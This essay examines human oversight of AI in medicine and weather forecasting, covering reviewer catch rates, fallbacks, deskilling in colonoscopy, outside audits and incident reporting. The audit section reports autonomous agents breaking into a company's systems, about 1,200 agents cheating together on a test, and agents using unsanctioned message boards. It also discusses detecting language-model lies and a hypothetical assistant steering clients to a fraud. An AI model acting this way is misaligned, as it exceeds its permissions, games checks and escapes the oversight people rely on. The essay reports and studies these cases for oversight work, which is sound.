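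A forecaster can compare several models that err in different ways and weight each one, while a doctor often has a single AI output to accept or reject. Suppose one model's typical error is 50 miles, another's is 100, and the errors are unrelated. A plain average of the two has a typical error of about 56 miles, which is worse than the better model alone. Giving the better model four times the weight reduces the error to about 45 miles, so the weaker model still helps a forecaster who knows how much weaker it is.

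Forecasters know this because they get rapid feedback. The National Hurricane Center issues a forecast every six hours and can check the first part of it half a day later. Its *Forecast Verification* page publishes the error of individual official forecasts back to 1970. The centre also has annual targets, and in 2025 it narrowly missed the Atlantic one for two-day track error, with 53.4 nautical miles against a goal of 52. Few hospitals could give an equivalent figure for their doctors' decisions to overrule alarms.

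This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by removing the feedback or the other models. Software can also do some of the weighing, as in an automatic blend that weights models by past performance. In the Atlantic in 2025, the official track forecast was slightly better than this blend up to four days ahead and slightly worse at five days. By September 2026 the blend was the best guidance on intensity, according to Local 10.

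### What a reviewer needs

Reviewing AI outputs takes time, and hospitals often buy AI to save time. Checking 10,000 outputs at two minutes each takes 333 hours, more than eight working weeks for one person. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors who used GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care but took longer. If a hospital allows less time for review but still requires a signature, it will have a record of review but may have lost most of the benefit.

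The reviewer also needs to be competent at the task and know the system's usual faults. A forecaster who knows that ECMWF's AI model underestimates strong winds can correct for this without understanding the cause. But competence is of little use unless the reviewer also has the authority to overrule the system. If dismissing an alert takes a written justification and a call to a senior colleague, while accepting it takes one click, a tired doctor will accept more wrong alerts regardless of policy.

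Independent evidence is probably the hardest condition to meet. To check an AI diagnosis, a doctor has to open the patient's record, examine the patient or order a test, because an AI summary of the record isn't independent evidence. Hurricane forecasters can check an AI forecast against aircraft measurements and models that work differently.

### Ways to organise and measure review

A hospital can ask doctors to record their own judgment before they see the AI's answer. The main reason to do this is that the hospital can later check whether the doctor or the AI was right when they disagreed. It doesn't prevent automation bias, since the dermatologists judged first and still abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that the AI contradicted. It is also unclear whether the order matters much for accuracy. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, also summarised in *AI Consilium*, AI improved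 diagnosis both as a first and as a second opinion, but doctors using it did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either role. Judging first requires a full reading of each case, so a busy department may want to do it only for a random sample.

The hospital can measure the catch rate directly by planting errors. If a reviewer catches 30 of 50, the estimate is 60%, plus or minus about 14 points. The planted cases must also include sound outputs. Otherwise, the hospital won't learn how often reviewers wrongly override the AI, and it will reward reviewers who reject everything. Errors that a colleague invents may be easier to spot than the AI's own. The hospital also has to withdraw each planted error before it can affect a patient.

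A second reader can look for natural errors in a sample of outputs that the first reviewer accepted. In the opening example, the reviewer accepts 9,568 outputs, of which 160 are wrong, so a sample of 500 would contain about eight errors. Eight errors are enough to notice a serious problem but too few to compare two reviewers. The second reader should work without seeing the AI's output, or the same suggestion can mislead both.

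Counting overrides takes the least work of any method and is the easiest to misread. The reviewer in the example overrides 432 outputs, or 4.3%, and 192 of those overrides, or 44%, are mistakes. A manager who saw only the 4.3% would conclude that the reviewer was catching nearly every error, because the system's true error rate is 4%. Someone has to follow up a sample of the overridden cases to find out whether the reviewer or the system was right.

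### Article 14 and the case against oversight rules

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while using them. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 will require deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

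These duties cover competence and authority well, but they cover time and independent evidence at most by implication. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Its reliance on awareness looks optimistic given the trial in Pakistan, where wrong AI recommendations lowered doctors' scores even though the doctors had learned to evaluate AI output critically.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. Worse, in Green's view, the policies legitimise bad systems. The promise of human review creates a false sense of security, so agencies adopt software they should have rejected, and they and the vendors can then shift responsibility to the human reviewer.

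Suppose a hospital board is hesitating to buy a sepsis model that misses a third of cases, and the vendor replies that a doctor always makes the final decision. That reply may well persuade the board, but it provides no evidence about patient safety unless someone has measured how many of the missed cases doctors find on their own.

Defenders of the AI Act can answer that it also requires risk management, accuracy and documentation, so a developer can't lawfully offer a human reviewer in place of a sound system. This answers part of the objection, but a buyer may still accept weak test results because there is a human reviewer. The hurricane record is a better reply to the claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but it comes from an unusually favourable setting. Green was writing about government decisions on individuals, where feedback is often slow or absent.

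Besides catching errors, a doctor can hear a patient's objection, explain a decision and change it. These are good reasons to keep a doctor involved even if doctors catch few AI errors, but not to count the doctor as a safety check.

Green would require agencies to justify human oversight with evidence, rather than simply remove the human. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that its use is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight, and then submit that case to public review. A hospital could supply much of this evidence by running the system without using its outputs in patient care, having its own staff review a sample of those outputs, and measuring the error rates of both the system and the staff.

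## Keeping a working alternative to the AI

A doctor who rejects an AI's sepsis score, or can't get one because the system is down, still has to decide how to treat the patient. Doing the work when the AI is wrong or unavailable requires a fallback, which consists of another method, the data and equipment for that method, people who can use it, and a rule for switching to it.

For a sepsis alarm, the alternative could be a paper points chart. Nurses would fill it in using a recent temperature, pulse and blood pressure, which they can measure without the alarm software. They need enough recent practice with the chart to do this quickly. The hospital might have them start the charts when no new score has appeared for 30 minutes, or when a ward gets fewer than half its usual alarms in a day. The alarm count matters because software that scores everyone too low raises few alarms, which staff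 could mistake for a quiet day.

### How far AI weather models depend on physics

The big weather centres still run physics-based models alongside the AI ones, so weather services seem to have a fallback. But most AI models need the physics-based ones for training and to start each forecast.

Google DeepMind trained its GraphCast model on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. *GraphCast* (2022) explains that ERA5 relies on the physics-based model that ECMWF ran for most of 2016. GraphCast therefore learned partly from that model's output. *FuXiWeather2* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls models trained on such reconstructions emulators of them, and warns that these models inherit errors in rain and near-surface weather.

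AI forecasts still depend on physics-based models every day, because the analysis that starts an AI forecast normally includes a short physics-based forecast. Taimar Ala, director of Estonia's Environment Agency, told ERR News' *Weatherman* that if someone switched off the physics-based models, machine learning would soon start making mistakes and eventually produce nonsense. A model like ECMWF's AIFS would have no fresh analysis for its next forecast. A service could use the AI's own short forecast in the analysis instead, but errors might then build up from one cycle to the next unless the developer had trained the model to correct them.

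A partial shutdown seems more likely to me. The analysis needs only a few hours of physics-based forecast, so a service could keep that and drop the physics-based forecasts for the following two weeks. The AI would run as before, but forecasters would lose the independent forecast they now compare it with.

### Forecasting directly from observations

Some newer models need much less physics. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes ObsCast, a regional system built at Microsoft that uses no physics-based output in training or in operation. One network learns to estimate the weather between stations from satellite, radar and station readings. Another forecasts the resulting maps hour by hour, up to 18 hours ahead.

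ObsCast predicted wind and humidity over the United States more accurately than NOAA's high-resolution physics-based model. Its advantage for rain lasted only four to eight hours, and its temperature forecasts were slightly less accurate than NOAA's after 14 hours when compared with weather station readings. Errors also grew near the Canadian border, where the system lacks continuous data on incoming weather. ObsCast could therefore be a fallback for forecasting tonight's temperatures, but not a hurricane five days away.

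FuXiWeather2 covers the whole world and forecasts ten days ahead. Once running, it needs only observations and its own previous forecast, and over the year to June 2024 it beat ECMWF's single physics-based forecast on 91% of the measures tested. It could probably keep working for a while without the physics-based models, but retraining it might be difficult because its training used ERA5 and simulated satellite readings. It also took ten days to settle after a cold start, so a service that wanted it as a backup would have to keep it running.

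*HealDA* (2026) presents another partial solution, an AI that produces starting conditions for existing AI models, though it too was trained on ERA5. The paper describes forecasting purely from observations as preliminary, with useful results mainly at short range. ECMWF has since announced, in *From observations to forecasts* (November 2026), that it was bringing its own direct-observation system into real time. The Met Office's *Exploring future forecasting* reports tests of Google's WeatherNext 3, which takes in live satellite data, but physics-based models still underpin Britain's severe weather warnings.

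### The pressure to cut

NOAA's main AI model needs only about 0.3% of the computing of its physics-based counterpart, so a service that runs both could save nearly all of the computing they use by dropping the physics-based model. Dropping it would look attractive in most years, because the AI is usually better on average and the physics-based model's value as a fallback shows mainly in rare events.

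So far, the American dispute has mostly been about staff and observations, which both kinds of model need. *Why the US may be unprepared for a deadly storm season* (Dineen, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people left NOAA in 2025 through dismissals and buyouts. In April 2026, five tornadoes struck near Kansas City after an afternoon forecast gave no chance of any. Several weather balloons in the region had gone up late or not at all that morning, which may have contributed to the missed forecast.

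The National Weather Service replied that its model performance "shows no evidence of degradation". The administration has also tried to rehire hundreds of people. CBS News' *National Weather Service ordered to resume twice-daily weather balloon launches* reports that offices must return to their old schedule after cuts at at least 13 of nearly 100 launch sites.

Researchers can test the effect of missing balloons directly by taking days with complete data and running the model twice, once with the balloon data and once without it. The tornado forecast and the average scores don't settle the matter, because forecasts miss tornadoes even when every balloon is launched, and a national average can barely change after a few days of bad forecasts in Kansas.

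Satellites are a longer-term worry because a new AI model can't make up for measurements that nobody took. The administration cut the planned GeoXO programme from six satellites to four and removed three of the five instruments from each, to reduce its lifetime cost from $19.6 billion to $13 billion. According to Business Today's *Trump satellite cuts could set US weather forecasting back nearly a decade*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, warned of a possible gap of several months in continuous coverage.

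Poorer countries face a similar temptation. Down To Earth's *The sky we stopped watching*, an opinion piece, argues that a free AI forecast removes a finance ministry's last budgetary reason to buy instruments. This is a prediction, and the article gives no example of a ministry cutting spending for this reason, but the incentive is real.

### Why a second AI is a weak backup

A hospital or weather service might instead buy a second AI. How much this helps depends on whether the two systems fail on the same cases. If each fails with probability p, and the correlation between their failures is ρ, then

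P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

The p² term is the chance that both systems fail if their failures are independent. The rest is the extra chance of joint failure from shared weaknesses. This extra chance can't exceed p(1 − p), because the two systems can't fail together more often than either fails alone. ρ is the fraction of that maximum that occurs.

Suppose the main system and its backup each fail 5% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail in 0.05², or 0.25%, of cases. If the correlation between their failures (ρ) is 0.5, both fail in 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 2.6%, of cases, which is about ten times as often. The backup then fails in more than half of the cases where the main system fails.

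A less accurate method can be a better backup if it fails for different reasons. For systems with different failure rates, the formula becomes

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If a points chart fails 15% of the time and its errors have a correlation of only 0.1 with the first AI's, both are wrong in about 1.5% of cases. The chart is wrong three times as often as the second AI, but pairing it with the first AI results in fewer cases where both methods are wrong. The hospital benefits only if someone can tell which method to believe when they disagree.

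A hospital can estimate ρ, the correlation between two systems' errors, from past cases. If each system gets 50 of 1,000 patients wrong, both should be wrong about the same two or three patients by chance. If the hospital finds 26 shared errors, ρ is about 0.5. Weather services have reason to expect a high ρ between AI models, which tended to underestimate the same record events. In KIT's *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026), Zhongwei Zhang, who led the study that found this, advises against relying on AI alone for high-risk uses.

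Different methods can also share equipment. FedScoop's *NWS transition to cloud supercomputing could help fuel AI weather prediction* reports that the National Weather Service has chosen Google Cloud as the main provider for its operational supercomputing. The agency will be able to shift capacity quickly between AI and physics-based models, which should help in a storm. But a serious outage at that provider could stop both kinds of model, even if they make different errors.

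### Whether doctors lose the skill to work without AI

A fallback that relies on doctors works only if they can still do the job without AI. The best-known evidence that they may lose this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI marks suspicious spots on the video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The system switched on automatically on some days and off on others.

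One study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 procedures, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

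Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been in more of a hurry, and Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study didn't report how long they spent looking. Even with the AI on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided a few months earlier. This could mean that the AI only partly made up for lost skill, or that the new patients had fewer adenomas.

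A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards, but the difference between before and afterwards was not significant after adjustment.

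The trial can't rule out a moderate loss. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the change after the AI was removed extends to a fall of roughly five points, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Pedersen and colleagues also note that the two studies measured different things. The Polish doctors still used AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so any effect may fade after doctors stop using AI. A hospital planning for a sudden outage should probably pay more attention to the Polish result, because its doctors will have been using the AI the day before.

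*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese hospital for three years with AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, welcomes the result but cautions that the research team included developers of the AI. Training with AI may even help. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), doctors who had trained with AI had better results in later independent work, although the study covered only six doctors. Together, these studies make skill loss a plausible risk of unknown size.

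### When the software stops or the supplier changes it

Hospitals already have downtime procedures for their electronic records. Typically, a manager declares the downtime, wards switch to printed forms, staff consult a read-only copy of recent records, and the laboratory phones in urgent results. Afterwards, staff type the paper entries into the electronic records.

This routine needs some additions to cover a failed AI alarm. The alarm may stop while everything else on the screen works normally, so the display should show when the software last computed a score. Scores can also be wrong after the alarm restarts. If a blood test was taken at eight o'clock but a nurse enters it at midnight, and the software records midnight as the time of the test, the model will treat an old result as new. The hospital should keep using paper charts and not rely on the scores until the recorded times are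 correct and new measurements have been entered.

Suppliers can also withdraw a working model. If a supplier gives 90 days' notice that it will replace its sepsis model, a hospital with 100 sepsis cases a month would see about 300 before the change, too few to reliably detect a five-point fall in sensitivity. To save time, the hospital could test the new version on stored cases, then run it silently beside the old one for the rest of the notice period. A better contract would require the supplier to keep the old version available until the hospital had finished testing, and to leave a working copy with a third party in case the supplier went bankrupt.

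Giving up an AI is easiest before anyone depends on it. Zhou's endoscopy unit at Stanford tried one for three months, found adenomas in 40.1% of patients with it and 41.8% without, and stopped using it.

### What it costs to stay in practice

| Remedy | What it maintains | Main cost | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular work without AI | Skill on real cases | Those patients lose any benefit of the AI | May not prevent skill loss |
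| Drills | The switching rule, forms and phone lists | Disruption for an hour or two | Too short to maintain skill |
| Simulation | Judgment on rare or difficult cases | Staff time and a library of cases with known answers | Less pressure than real work |
| Retained staff | Experience and capacity for slower work | Salaries | Skill can still fade without practice |

The evidence is mixed on whether regular work without AI prevents loss of skill. The Polish doctors did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI, so if the AI did harm their skill, that much practice did not prevent it. The Japanese doctors worked under a similar arrangement and showed no decline.

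Practising without AI also puts patients at a disadvantage. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a randomised comparison of American veterans' hospitals. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 sites with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 without it. Given that 4.9-point difference between the changes, a doctor who does 300 colonoscopies a year, 30 of them without AI, would miss adenomas in one or two extra patients a year. That may be acceptable if the hospital would need the skill in an outage, but not if it could maintain the skill just as well with recorded cases.

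Simulation avoids this problem. Doctors can examine recorded videos with the AI's marks removed, and forecasters can work through old storms with the AI forecasts hidden, then check their answers immediately. For 20 doctors, two hours every three months comes to 160 hours a year, about four working weeks for one person. But a video can't test how well a doctor handles the camera, so some unaided practice on patients may still be necessary. Drills take less time and test something more basic, such as whether the night shift can find the forms.

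None of this helps if there are too few people to do the work without the AI. In the Swedish breast screening trial, AI cut the number of readings by 44%. A clinic that reduced its radiologists' hours to match would have only 56% of the hours it needed to return to double reading. The clinic could postpone routine screening for a few days, but an emergency department can't make patients with sepsis wait.

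An agency can fill the posts of experienced staff faster than it can replace their experience. CBS News' *National Weather Service faces hurricane season with less experienced staff, missing data* reported in July 2026 that the agency was hiring hundreds of entry-level employees after losing about 15% of its staff. These employees will probably learn the job with AI forecasts available from their first day, so they will need deliberate practice working without those forecasts.

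## Outside audits and the investigation of failures

A hospital that has spent a year installing a sepsis model has little desire to find out that the model misses half of sepsis cases, and the developer has even less. Outside checks exist largely because of this reluctance. They differ in how free the checker is to ask unwelcome questions and publish the answers.

### Who asks, who pays and who sees the result

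| Who checks | Who chooses the questions | Who pays | Who usually sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Its own managers and clinicians | The deployer | The same managers, rarely anyone else |
| Paid outside auditor | Client and auditor, by contract | Usually the organisation under audit | The client, which decides what to publish |
| Regulator | The law and the regulator's staff | Taxpayers, and industry through fees | The regulator, with a summary for the public |
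| Independent researchers | The researchers, as far as their access allows | Universities, grants and donors | Anyone who reads the paper |

A hospital that deploys a model knows its own patients but needs money and staff to test it. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports that US hospitals were more likely to evaluate predictive models locally if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger group or had built models themselves. Most hospitals (79%) got such models from the supplier of their electronic records. A poorer hospital may therefore use the same model as a richer one without testing it locally. Verma and colleagues say that outsiders rarely see the results of internal audits and don't regard them as independent.

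A paid auditor may have skills that the hospital lacks, but a dissatisfied hospital can hire a more lenient one the next year. Europe's notified bodies, which assess medical devices before sale, have a milder form of this problem. A member state designates and supervises them, but the manufacturer chooses one and pays its fees. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of most stand-alone high-risk systems may assess their own systems without a notified body.

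Independent researchers can study any question for which they can get the data. Data is fairly easy to get in weather forecasting, where much of it is public. In medicine, researchers usually need data from a hospital that already uses the product. Epic's first sepsis model had been on sale for about three years before the critical external study appeared.

Even unpaid investigators may not be free to choose their questions. In July 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers from two non-profit organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated without payment. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven agreed questions, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public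 information. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists what the agreement left out, including whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how far the breach went. Nearly all the data came from one week, although OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May.

Despite its restricted scope, the report found that about 1,200 agents had helped one another cheat on a test and that 700 had joined the attack. The restriction left other questions unanswered more than it softened these findings.

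### A medical audit from start to finish

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out the fullest published procedure for auditing a clinical AI system. Its example is software for detecting hip fractures on X-rays.

The auditor first defines what the software is for and what benefits it should bring. Here, a detected fracture leads to admission under the orthopaedic team, and the hospital hopes for faster surgery and fewer unnecessary scans. Another hospital might use the same software only to reorder its X-ray queue, and would need a different definition of failure. The auditor also names any outcome so bad that it should never happen.

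The next step is to map what could go wrong, from taking the X-ray to treating the patient. Engineers call this failure modes and effects analysis. They score each failure for how often it occurs, how severe it is and how hard it is to detect, and usually multiply the scores. In an example from *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*, a model that gives faulty predictions because it is not robust scores 3 × 8 × 10 = 240, while a hardware failure scores 1 × 5 × 1 = 5. The hardware failure is fairly severe, but staff would notice it at once. Liu and colleagues warn that these scores only help rank which risks need attention, and that no threshold score makes a system safe.

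The auditor then collects documents, earlier test results and suitable cases. The training data is a low priority because good results on it prove little. A description of the people in it is more useful because it suggests which patients the model may handle badly.

Testing begins with a review of the errors. In the hip audit, many errors involved abnormal bones or joints, such as those of patients with Paget's disease, so the auditor labelled every such case in the test set. The software was wrong in 50% of these cases, compared with 2.5% overall.

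Subgroup tests can also show what a model has learned. Liu and colleagues describe software for detecting a collapsed lung on chest X-rays that had an AUROC of 0.87 overall, but 0.94 on images that showed a chest drain and 0.77 on those that didn't. A drain is a treatment for a collapsed lung, so the software did best on patients whose doctors had already made the diagnosis. Error rates from small subgroups are imprecise, though. If five of ten cases are wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%, so the auditor should confirm the finding in a larger sample.

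The auditor also tests the system on deliberately altered inputs and worst cases. Researchers who tested a Covid-19 detector this way found that the position of a patient's shoulders, or the marker showing left and right, could mislead it.

Finally, the developer and the hospital have to decide how to respond. The developer can retrain the model or change its threshold. The hospital can add human checks, stop using the software for some patients, or withdraw it. For the hip software, the proposed response was further monitoring and, if the weakness proved real, excluding deformed hips. Excluding them works only if staff can recognise a deformity before the software runs, and it may mean slower care for those patients. Liu and colleagues also suggest agreeing in advance on a minimum level of performance below which the hospital will stop using the system, so that it doesn't have to argue about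 this after a bad result.

Someone who helped write the framework carried out the hip audit, so it demonstrates the method but doesn't show how well an ordinary hospital would apply it. More recent proposals examine problems that a test of single outputs can miss. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), auditors rate every decision on the way to a diagnosis, using only the evidence available at that point, because a correct final answer can follow a dangerous delay or an unsafe test. They then return to the first serious error and check whether corrective feedback fixes it without causing another. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes measuring how often the clinician and the model are wrong about the same patient. That would show whether human review is likely to help, but the proposal is still conceptual, and hospitals would have to repeat the audit after every change to the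 model.

### What each level of access can establish

Liu and colleagues think auditors can get most of the benefit of full access by querying a model without seeing inside it. Casper, Ezell and colleagues disagree in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024).

Auditors can use queries to measure error rates and to prove that a particular failure exists, but queries are much weaker evidence that a failure doesn't exist. If an auditor runs n random cases and sees no dangerous error, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true error rate p is the value at which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly 3/n. After 1,000 clean cases, the software could still make a dangerous error in about one case in 333. A developer who knows the test cases can also correct the answers to those cases without fixing the underlying fault.

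An auditor with access to documents and logs can find out where a fault came from and what people knew about it. Casper and colleagues include training data, design decisions and the developer's internal tests in this kind of access. It may be the most valuable kind for accountability, because querying the system cannot reveal, for example, that the developer saw poor results for older patients and released the product anyway.

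Auditors can search for failures more systematically when they have access to the model itself. They can calculate which small change to an image would alter the score most, instead of trying changes at random. They can also test the model separately from the filters around it, or look for information in its internal values. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. If auditors can't recover a user's politics from those values, that is stronger evidence against pandering than many neutral answers, although the methods are still imperfect.

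Goyal and colleagues tested how much access matters by simulating three audits. The first estimated how differently a model treated two groups, and more queries and computing power helped much more than access to the model's internals. The second tried to catch a developer who secretly substituted the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.50), while full access raised the AUROC to roughly 0.69 on average.

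The third audit looked for lies by language models. With 3,000 transcripts but no internal values, the AUROC was 0.90. With 100 transcripts and the values from one internal layer it was 0.92, and with 3,000 transcripts and that layer it was 0.98. But auditing tools that scored 0.99 on the kind of lie used to train them averaged only 0.67 on other kinds. The first two audits used very small models, so their exact figures won't carry over to a hospital product. Together, the three audits still suggest that Liu and colleagues are right about measuring accuracy across groups of patients, and that Casper and colleagues are right about detecting deception.

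The same limits apply after a failure. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, imagine a financial advice firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can check its logs and the documents the assistant retrieved, but only the developer can look for poisoned training data. A regulator with only the outputs has to experiment on a substitute model and can draw only weak conclusions, especially if the developer has since updated the assistant.

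### Learning and blame

Aviation separates investigating the causes of an accident from punishing people for it. Under the international rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents. In the United States, a court hearing a claim for damages may not admit the National Transportation Safety Board's report, though it can use the investigators' factual findings. Pilots can also report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which has no power to discipline them. Courts and regulators can still hold their own inquiries, so these protections don't give anyone immunity.

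Hospitals investigate failures on a smaller scale in morbidity and mortality meetings, where surgeons discuss deaths and complications without assigning blame. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar meetings for AI. Reviewers would record what exposed the failure, how the risk arose, how it affected care and what should change, with a named person responsible for the change. In one example, an AI system accepts a pill bottle's instruction to take methotrexate daily, when the patient should take it weekly. The remedies include an automatic check on dosing frequency and a pharmacist's review. Reviewers would also record missing logs as a separate fault.

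Two reviewers agreed on all 20 classifications across five illustrative cases, but both had apparently helped write the framework. The larger difference from aviation is that the hospital would be investigating software it chose itself, and might never share the result.

Official reporting systems are used both to learn from failures and to enforce the rules. American manufacturers of medical devices must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving their devices, and the FDA can then take action against the manufacturer. This requirement doesn't cover decision support software that falls outside the legal definition of a device.

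In the EU, Article 73 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them, or 10 days after learning of a death. Developers must also investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. For AI that is itself a medical device, the article covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because the device rules already require reports of death and serious harm. Article 73 will probably have little effect until the high-risk rules apply.

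Voluntary collections such as the AI Incident Database fill some of the gaps, but they depend heavily on news coverage. The invented towns on the Idaho weather map were included because they were public and funny. A mistakenly low sepsis score is less likely to make the news, so these collections may miss it.

### Why a missed diagnosis may leave no report

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 reports to the FDA between 2010 and 2023 for 823 AI devices. Two product types, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. (The paper also attributes more than 98% of reports to fewer than five devices, but by its counts, four devices could account for at most 82%.) These products may not be especially bad, since their makers may be more diligent about reporting.

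The reports were poor. All of them lacked the location of the event, and 32% lacked the date. Only two were classed as deaths, and the reporter did not believe the device was to blame in either case.

Recalls provide stronger evidence that reports are missing. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched the FDA's database and safety notices from 18 European countries for 903 AI devices. They found nothing for 826 of them, yet manufacturers had recalled 22 of those 826, about half of the 43 recalls in the study. Some manufacturers may have found the fault before it hurt anyone, and a search by product name can miss reports. Even so, a lack of reports is poor evidence that a device is safe.

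The FDA's categories are part of the problem. A glucose monitor that shows the wrong number has malfunctioned, but a model can work as built and still do worse on one hospital's patients than on those in its training data. Babic and colleagues argue that such faults don't fit the usual idea of a malfunction.

Failures may also go unnoticed. If software gives a low score to a scan with a small tumour, another hospital may find the tumour 18 months later. Someone there would have to look up the old scan, discover that software had scored it, decide that the score contributed to the miss, and file a report. If each of those four steps happened half the time, one miss in 16 would be reported. Plane crashes are noticed without this kind of detective work, so copying aviation's rules for investigation would not be enough. Hospitals would also have to look for misses, for instance by checking the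 earlier AI scores of every patient with a late diagnosis.

### The case against compulsory audits

The most obvious objection is cost. Clinicians have to relabel cases by hand, which would be hardest on the hospitals with the least money. But many hospitals buy the same product, so much of the work needs to be done only once. A regulator could make the developer pay for a full audit so that each hospital has to run only a shorter local test, though even that would burden a small hospital.

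The complaint that auditors have no agreed standard is harder to answer. Two competent auditors could choose different subgroups and reach opposite verdicts on the same software. Casper and colleagues recommend that auditors at least disclose their methods and their access to the system, so that readers can judge how much weight to give a pass. This is a reason to require published audits before requiring anyone to pass one.

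An audit can also do harm by reassuring people. A hospital may stop checking a certified product, and the certificate may describe a version that no longer exists. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that findings lapse automatically when the conditions they depend on change. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving to or from the companies they audit. A new body would supervise the auditors, modelled on the one the US Congress created in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to oversee the auditors of company accounts. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain from these rules, but the rules would constrain those organisations too.

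Developers object most to the risk of exposing trade secrets. The risk is real, and Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders can extract training data or copy a model's abilities even through ordinary queries. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can work at the developer's offices under confidentiality agreements, as nuclear inspectors do at power stations, or run their tests remotely without copying the model. If queries can answer an auditor's question, the developer could also allow more queries instead of giving internal access.

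### Standards and auditors in 2026

The general standards that existed by 2026 mostly concerned management. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation governs its AI, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, covers the bodies that certify such organisations. A certificate shows that a company has procedures for testing and correcting its products, but not that a particular product, such as a model for detecting sepsis, works.

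In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that standards for outside assessment of the most advanced general-purpose models were at an early stage. They defined four levels of assurance and placed the best existing practice at the lowest. They judged the top two levels not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. Organisations such as METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute were already testing these models, but the accreditation scheme for auditors that the paper recommends was still a proposal.

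Regulators and notified bodies examined medical AI products before sale, but there was much less oversight afterwards. Liu and colleagues did not specify who should carry out their audit, because it needs clinical and computing skills that medical schools don't teach together. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists recommends that each imaging department appoint a suitably skilled radiologist to audit its AI regularly, but few radiologists have the skills.

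## Professionals who sign for AI-drafted advice

Most AI advice reaches a client without an outside audit, but a professional has often signed it. Whoever signs a court filing, an expert report or an official study vouches for all of it, even if another person or an AI wrote the draft. This rule is much older than AI. A solicitor already answers for a trainee's research, and holding the solicitor accountable doesn't require knowing how the trainee, or a language model, arrived at it.

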